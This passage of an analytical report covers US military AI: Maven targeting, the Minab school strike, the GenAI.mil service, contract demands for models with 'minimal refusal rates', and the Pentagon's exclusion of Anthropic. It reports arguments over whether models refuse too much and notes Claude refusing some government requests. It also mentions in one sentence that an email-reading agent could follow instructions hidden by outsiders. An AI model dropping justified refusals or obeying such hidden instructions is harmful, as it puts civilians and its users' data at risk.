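| Target nomination | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other means of attack by distance, fuel and time to strike | Select the target and the means of attack |
| Approval | Keeps the proposed strike and the intelligence behind it in one place | Approve or reject the strike |
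| Strike and assessment | Passes on the order and shows the effects through sensor feeds | Carry out the strike and judge the damage |

Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024 and has added more since. Most of the platform's benefit may come from combining these sources, which depends as much on ordinary software as on AI.

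The yellow boxes that mark detected objects make Maven's object detection look more reliable than it is. In earlier tests, its models identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The models did worse outside deserts, which dominated their training images. They have probably improved since, but if their error rates are still anywhere near these, human confirmation of the labels is essential.

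CSIS concluded that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but its analysis contains no figures on how long officers take to approve a strike, how often they reject one, or how often strikes hit the wrong target.

The steps above also suit missile launchers and ships better than buildings. Analysts usually put fixed sites such as bases and factories on target lists well before a war. The main danger with these sites is an old record that nobody has rechecked, and a better object detector would not necessarily help.

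### What language models do in Maven

Language models entered Maven later than computer vision. In 2023 Palantir demonstrated a chatbot helping to plan an attack in an imaginary scenario. In November 2024 the company announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on such networks, and CSIS wrote in 2026 that Claude had powered the platform's language functions up to then. Palantir has since had to plan for other models because the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

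Officers can ask the model questions in ordinary language, have it search documents they upload, or use it to build simple tools without writing code. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. Language models also do office work, including in a tool that searches the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign governments, a notoriously slow process.

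An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats this without explaining how the official measured the gains, so the claim deserves little weight.

There is some dispute over how close the models come to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. This work could still influence which places analysts look at first.

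Claude may not have been the only language model used in the Iran campaign. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration told a federal court it had used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to enable strikes on Iran. The administration was defending a Musk data centre in a lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Grok may also have run outside Maven.

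### How much faster and cheaper

The best-known measurement comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. The exercises initially tested one sequence, in which soldiers fed in surveillance data, let AI pick out potential targets, and passed those targets digitally to a unit that could fire on them. John Cogbill, one of the corps' generals, described this sequence in a conference speech (MeriTalk, 2024).

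*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied how the corps used Maven. With about 20 people, the corps matched the efficiency of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people, and many regard it as the best in American military history.

This is a very large difference, and at least some of it is probably real. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war fought two decades earlier with older communications and sensors, so it cannot isolate the effect of AI. The figure of 20 people covers only the cell and excludes the engineers and image specialists whose work it relies on. The corps had also spent years developing the tools with companies and intelligence agencies, as the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes, so an ordinary unit might do less well. The corps could also have matched the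 Iraq cell's efficiency without matching its accuracy.

Other figures cover single steps. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a lobby group, reports that the time needed to pass on targeting data fell from 12 hours in 2020 to under a minute. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that, in the Iran war, AI cut the time needed to get threat warnings to aircraft cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That is a commander's estimate, but faster warnings protect aircrew and put few other people at risk.

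Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* also quotes Probasco's report of an ultimate goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One commander would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. If 20 people shared the work and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. At that pace, human approval could easily become a formality.

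### The first weeks of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools".

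The use of AI is therefore well established, but its effect on the number of strikes is unclear. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets on the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform, but does not explain the baseline. That number also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in the region and how many targets planners had prepared in advance. The Washington Institute reports more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The first day's number was about three times that average, as one would expect if planners had prepared a long list beforehand.

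By July, Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Cooper maintains that the campaign achieved its military objectives in under 40 days, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Maven could help leaders strike more targets, but the additional strikes did not end the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

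### What is established about the Minab school

On the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor revised an earlier count of 168 dead to 156, including 120 pupils. Boys and girls studied on separate floors, and 73 of the 120 pupils killed were boys, though news reports often call it a girls' school. Many parents had half an hour or less between hearing that the school was closing and the first missile.

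The physical evidence points to the United States. At least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the cluster of buildings around the school, according to a visual investigation in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no official has offered evidence for this. Two sources told CBS News that Israel's military was not operating in the area.

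The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website and social media accounts, so anyone who checked could have learned that it was a school.

US military investigators preliminarily found that the United States had carried out the attack, two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) in March. The government has not formally accepted this finding. As of June, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, according to Airwars. The evidence for American responsibility is about as strong as it can be without an admission.

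The Pentagon has apparently not yet published its findings. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor found the report still unreleased on 26 November.

The only published official findings come from the United Nations. In September its fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reported the mission's conclusion that American forces acted recklessly before striking the school and a sports centre in Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission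 also cannot bring cases itself, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

### Competing accounts of the cause

Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence, which several news organisations reported separately and fits the satellite images of the wall. The building was on an American target list, and one source believed the list described it as a factory, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to The New York Times, one reason nobody had corrected the record was that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and had paid less attention to Iran's navy.

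A more serious allegation is that officials ignored warnings. Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly indicated that the old intelligence needed to be verified again, and that officials passed over them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports. If so, officials chose not to act on information in the software that could have prevented the strike.

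The evidence for over-reliance on AI is weaker. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review named outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing factors. The article's headline goes further than these findings. The review itself would be the most authoritative source, but the public has only second-hand accounts of it.

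Other sources reject the focus on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that human reviewers working from old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. A comparison of old and new satellite images would have revealed the new wall and a separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company generally says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets. This does not really answer the charge that people relied on the software too much. Claims about the evidence are also hard to assess while the Pentagon withholds its review.

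Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. It is plausible that he did not know, because a company may see little of how customers use its model on a classified network. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive part in selecting the target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, citing the investigation.

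On current evidence, AI probably did not pick out the school as a new target. The site seems to have been on a list already, and people have made comparable errors without AI, as in 1988, when an overwhelmed American warship crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Maven could still have contributed by making an old record look as trustworthy as a new one, or by helping planners approve more targets than they could check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up errors based on false assumptions.

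Lack of time is a weak excuse, because the missiles struck on the war's first morning and planners had probably chosen the target, and could have checked it, before the fighting began. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence itself showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. While expanding its tools for finding targets, the Pentagon had reportedly cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians, and those cuts may have contributed to the strike.

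Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that compares satellite images over time could plausibly catch another case like the wall at Minab. Lewis said militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

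## GenAI.mil, the US military's general-purpose AI service

Maven serves people who plan and carry out operations. Most of the Pentagon's three million service members, civilian employees and contractors do at least some routine work, such as writing reports, managing contracts and filling in travel forms. The Pentagon runs a website for this work, GenAI.mil, where staff can use government versions of commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026.

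### The 2025 awards

The Pentagon signed contracts with AI suppliers before it had a service to offer their models on. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and AI Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). OpenAI had received its contract in June, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and the others followed weeks later.

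The companies were to develop AI agents for "key national security missions". The Pentagon did not say which missions, though it had earlier shown interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. All four contracts are other transaction agreements, flexible deals for prototypes that are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. They run for two years, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*.

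The companies must compete for individual orders within the $200 million ceilings, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). HigherGov lists a potential value of only $1,999,999 for OpenAI's agreement, about one percent of the sum the Pentagon announced, but that may just reflect how officials recorded the deal.

It is also unclear how carefully the Pentagon tested the models before it made the awards. DefenseScoop asked the Chief Digital and AI Office whether and how it had vetted them, and did not get a full answer. The question was especially awkward for xAI, because Grok had recently produced antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than these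 four contracts allowed.

Signing first and testing later is defensible for a prototype. But Khlaaf also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing, so fewer people were left to check the prototypes afterwards.

### The launch and the wait for ChatGPT

GenAI.mil went live on 9 December 2025. The official announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, 2025), promised free training and said all tools on the site were certified for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. It also said that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but gave no error rates.

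The launch was hasty. Staff saw a pop-up on their screens, and some had not heard of the project, according to DefenseScoop reporting that Fortune (2026) cited. Some also doubted that the site was genuine. Posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth ended those doubts, according to an article on Joint Base San Antonio's website.

Officials said in December that ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's Claude would soon follow. Claude never arrived because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The War Department announced in February that ChatGPT was coming (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). On 16 June OpenAI expected it to appear in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It appeared on 31 August "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT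 today*).

These dates give a rough idea of how long security authorisation takes. The launch came almost seven months after the announcement and about eight weeks later than OpenAI had expected. Some of that time probably went into contract terms and building the custom version, so seven months is an upper limit for authorisation alone. That is still long for unclassified work, given Hegseth's 30-day target for new models.

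The wait left Gemini as the only model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. Google had an advantage in being first because, as Maginative noted, a version of its cloud was already cleared for Secret data by July 2025. OpenAI and xAI had no comparable cloud business.

The new product, ChatGPT Mil, offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom assistants. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that it is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Data stays inside the government's systems, and OpenAI does not use it to train its public models, according to a statement in Breaking Defense. In May, SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would also offer products from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia through GenAI.mil.

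### How many people use it, and for what

Nearly all the usage figures come from Pentagon officials, who count different things. An official told DefenseScoop in early February that 1.1 million unique users had visited the site, and by then all but one of the armed services had made it their preferred AI platform. The total reached 1.2 million in April (DefenseScoop, 2026) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). These totals include anyone who tried the site once.

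Michael, the under secretary who oversees the service, made a much stronger claim in June, saying that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). This is hard to believe given the official figures that CDO Magazine (2026) cited in May, which were 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts since the launch, or about 44 prompts per user in more than five months. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have sent 57 million in 38 days. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office said only that over 1.6 million people "have used" the site in its first six months.

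By September, use had probably become more regular. The Pentagon's top AI officer reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If that is right, well over half the workforce was using the service soon after ChatGPT and Grok were added. Officials counted about half a million of them as "power users", a term with no standard meaning (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

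Superiors have told staff to use the tool, so high usage does not necessarily mean that staff find it helpful. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official described an "edict" that nobody on the official's team may bring in work they have not run through AI at least once. The official's aim was partly to make people learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but such orders also raise the usage figures.

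Most of the known uses are clerical. Michael mentioned job descriptions and the annual reports that offices owe to Congress. He described a user who cut 200 hours of staff time on the reports to five by uploading the source papers and asking for a draft. An Army contracting officer at Fort Hood in Texas uses the site for contract support. In June the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching policy documents, onto the site. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that a GenAI.mil Task Force also helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division streamline their work.

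Michael's example is an anecdote, and there seem to be no published measurements of time saved or of errors. When asked about hallucinations, he said there were guardrails and compared the rules to those for a web browser. Such rules address misuse but not the model's mistakes. Staff can see who wrote a web page, but a model gives them a finished draft that a busy employee may sign without checking. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list, so most users had presumably started using the service untrained.

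### Missing functions

Another official, who spoke to Vincent anonymously in September, warned against overselling the Pentagon's progress. This official pays for Claude privately and said they got as much done with it in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API to let other software use the model, could not work inside the official's email, and did not let the official build agents.

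The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and the tasks may not have been the same. The official blamed the site's lack of connections to email and other programs, not the quality of its models. That explanation is plausible, because a model that can read an inbox and act in other programs saves its user a lot of copying and pasting.

The complaint about agents conflicts with other evidence. DefenseScoop reported in April that staff were creating agents on GenAI.mil, the task force taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them in July, and the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office counted hundreds of thousands of them. Probably most of these are customised assistants that work within the site, while the official wanted agents that could act in other software. The official might also have lacked access to the feature.

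The Pentagon said in August that it would add features to ChatGPT Mil over time, but it does not seem to have announced programming access or email integration by early December. There are good security reasons to move slowly, because an agent with access to an inbox could leak sensitive messages or follow instructions that an outsider had hidden in an email.

### What the contracts contain

The contracts behind the 2025 awards stayed secret until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of documents it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a closer relationship than an ordinary software purchase. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. In return, they could receive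 test data and briefings on military operations, threats and plans.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future models, including their own. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment, adding that the companies' forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and stressed risks that suited their interests. This is a fair objection to relying on the forecasts alone, but the Pentagon should still ask for them because the companies know their unreleased models best.

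OpenAI agreed to place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, in an amendment dated 27 February 2026 that extended its work to classified networks. The company had announced that cleared engineers would help the government and that safety researchers would also be involved. The government blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The documents for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence of laxer oversight at those companies because The Intercept is still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

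Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment. OpenAI said its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept countered that the wording permits anything the government considers legal. The terms OpenAI published partly support this criticism. For example, the ban on domestic law enforcement exempts whatever the law already permits.

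### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The most disputed clause, in an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract labelled P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". It defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a user's request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* also describes a separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicating that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day.

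OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the final contract did not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower, because it would also be true if the two sides had signed the clause and later replaced it.

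The government gave conflicting accounts of whether P00003 was the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, without giving a date. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text below it.

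OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for such models. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed. The signed document suggests that it did, but the draft and the final version may have had the same number. The final P00003 would probably settle the question. The disclosed text does not define a minimal rate or specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind. There is no evidence that the clause applied to ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, where OpenAI said its models have safeguards at the model and platform levels.

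### The case for fewer refusals, and against

Armed forces have ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. Companies train their public models to refuse many requests about violence, weapons and hacking, partly because they cannot tell who is asking. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for instance, declines to help prioritise drone strikes. An officer planning a lawful strike could get the same refusal, and so might a medic asking about nerve agents or an analyst studying a bomb-making manual. An "any lawful use" term would not solve the problem on its own, because it changes what the company permits but not how it trained the model.

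Hegseth said in a January speech, quoted by LexBlog, that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Other suppliers have made similar adjustments. Reason cited a Verge report that even Anthropic's government models had "looser guardrails" than its public ones.

Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thinks that "minimal refusal" likely means few or no safeguards. The Pentagon may only have wanted the model to stop rejecting legitimate requests, but an overall refusal rate counts justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, so a company could lower it by removing both. The model would then also help a user who asked for something illegal or had misunderstood an order. Supervisors and lawyers might still catch the problem, but that is less likely when a decision takes seconds or an agent completes many steps on its own. A list of permitted tasks, with separate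 tests for mistaken and justified refusals, would give the military most of what it needs at less risk.

Khlaaf also objects to private companies deciding questions of warfare that are a state's responsibility, including which guardrails a military's models should have. The Pentagon makes much the same complaint about usage restrictions. In place of the companies' judgement, Khlaaf wants independent assessment of the risks, while the Pentagon relies on existing law and its own policies.

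## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon's objection to usage restrictions led to an open break with Anthropic in February 2026. The company insisted on keeping two limits on how the military could use its model Claude, and Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded by excluding the company from the Pentagon's supply chain. By October the Pentagon had apparently stopped using Claude. A federal court in California ruled that the government had acted illegally, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different statute.

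### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work until early 2026. The article quotes Michael, the under secretary, recalling a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised how dependent they might be on one supplier.

Anthropic had already loosened its usage restrictions for national security customers. Its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising the facts in the appeals court's opinion. Both prohibitions conflicted with Hegseth's January instruction to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts.

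The two sides negotiated for months. In mid-February, a senior official told Axios that it was often unclear what the two prohibitions covered, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). This is a real problem because, for instance, a ship's gun that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles might or might not count as lethal autonomous warfare. But more precise definitions could have solved much of the problem.

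Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term. The deadline in the January strategy was more than four months later. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In his announcement, quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he called the company's people "Leftwing nut jobs" and said they had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. Both sides could later use the statement in court, Anthropic by citing the insult as a sign of political hostility and the government by citing the rest as a sign that the dispute was about the contract. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence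 contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

### The formal order

After the announcements, Hegseth signed a determination on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic received notice by email on 4 March but did not get the determination until 19 March, according to its opening brief in the appeal (Anthropic, 2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which made the deadline 2 September.

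The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Yet it required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A gradual withdrawal was sensible, since the war with Iran had just begun and Claude was part of Maven. But if Claude could stay in use during a war, it is hard to see why the risk was too urgent for Hegseth to hear Anthropic's reply before acting.

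### The move to other models

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He said Maven had switched "months ago" and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

The migration now appears to be complete, about a month late. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to a Korean news story by 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish report, also dated the withdrawal to more than a month after the deadline. The evidence is second-hand but consistent. It is less clear whether the withdrawal covers the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon and had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 earlier in the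 year.

The delay is unsurprising because staff had to remove Claude separately from each of the many systems it was built into, and any replacement then needed its own security authorisation. Scientific American quoted an expert as saying that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He had an obvious interest in saying so and offered no test results. His case against relying on a single model was more convincing, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors.

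### What the replacement suppliers agreed to

OpenAI quickly replaced Anthropic. Its contract amendment for classified networks is dated 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* (Harvey, 2026) was already describing the change of suppliers on 2 March.

OpenAI's written limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons resemble the Anthropic limits that the Pentagon had just rejected. OpenAI's are probably weaker, given The Intercept's criticism that their wording allows anything the government considers legal, though the Pentagon may instead have accepted from OpenAI what it would not accept from Anthropic. If the criticism is right, the Pentagon decides what the OpenAI contract forbids, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed more.

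Much less is known about Google and xAI because their contracts for classified networks are not public. The phrase "lawful operational use" in the Pentagon's May announcement suggests that all eight suppliers accepted some version of the term, but a company could have negotiated exceptions.

### What the statute requires

The exclusion that remains in force is under section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress wrote it to let agencies shut out information technology that endangers national security. The ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), sets out its requirements. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington.)

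| Element | What the statute requires | What happened to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk | A risk that someone will tamper with a product in one of the listed ways | Hegseth found that Claude presented a significant risk |
| Necessity | A written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing the risk | Determination of 3 March |
| Less intrusive measures | A written finding that none are reasonably available | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic and did not merely end its contracts |
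| Scope | The determination must specify which purchasing actions it allows | The Pentagon barred Anthropic as a supplier and as a subcontractor on its work |
| Notice and reply | The supplier hears of the plan and can respond before the decision, or afterwards in urgent cases | Notice came on 4 March, after the decision |
| Court review | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and no review elsewhere | Anthropic filed on 9 March |

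The definition of the risk has two parts, an act and its purpose. The act is to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product at any stage from design to retirement. The purpose is to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information on it. A Chinese supplier that hid a switch in a router would plainly meet both parts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, so most of the case was about whether "manipulate" covers openly stated restrictions.

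The requirement about less intrusive measures may favour Anthropic more. Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, observed that the Pentagon used a statute that agencies rarely invoke instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The best reason for going further is that ending Anthropic's contracts would not have removed Claude from the products of other contractors, such as Palantir. But the Pentagon could have told those contractors which models it would accept.

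### How the majority read it

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion of 25 September, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both had hinted at their views during oral argument in May. Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic argued that the statute was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, and therefore required ill intent. The majority disagreed, relying on ordinary definitions of the statute's verbs. To "manipulate" means to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and to "deny" means to decline to grant or allow. Neither definition includes a motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges wrote that what mattered was "*what*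 Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in the case.

On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it to refuse some tasks, and denies the Pentagon the use of Claude when the model refuses. The company had admitted to building in such restrictions, including one that stops Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The majority added that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and that the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. The judges therefore thought the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. They also thought that assessments of national security called for "more deference" to the department.

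The text gives the majority some support, because Congress put the word "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. But the definition of "manipulate" is so wide that it excludes almost nothing, since every developer skilfully arranges the design of its own product. That leaves "deny" as almost the only limit on what the statute covers, and any supplier that restricts the use of its product denies something.

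The majority's evidence also combines restrictions from Claude's training with restrictions in the contract. Claude's refusals came from its training, but Hegseth had demanded a change to the contract, so the refusals are weak evidence that the Pentagon needed the new term. The disagreement about the overseas operation is better evidence because it concerned the contract.

Anthropic also made two constitutional claims. One was that the Pentagon had denied it due process, or a fair procedure. The majority answered that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. The court's docket shows that Anthropic had received the decision on its objection by 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect. A chance to object is worth less to a company that has already lost its contracts, but the statute allows the Pentagon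 to exclude a company before hearing its objection when the need is urgent. The claim therefore depends largely on whether a court is willing to question whether the need was urgent.

The other claim was that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, in violation of the First Amendment. According to the majority, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. The timing fits this explanation, since the exclusion came within days of the refusal. Trump's insults suggest that the company's politics also played some part, but a government can dislike a supplier's politics and still have a genuine reason to stop buying from it.

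The appeals court majority concluded that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

### What Henderson answered

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the oral argument, dissented. According to CCIA, her dissent dealt only with the meaning of "supply chain risk", so it did not address the majority's reasoning on due process or free speech.

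Henderson used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, together with the statute's legislative history, and reached the opposite result. Henderson thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Under a common rule, a general phrase at the end of a list covers things similar to the items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious functions, so under this rule it would refer to comparable tampering.

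Henderson also objected that, under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. This is a serious problem for the majority, because a statute about risk would then apply automatically to an ordinary disagreement over a licence.

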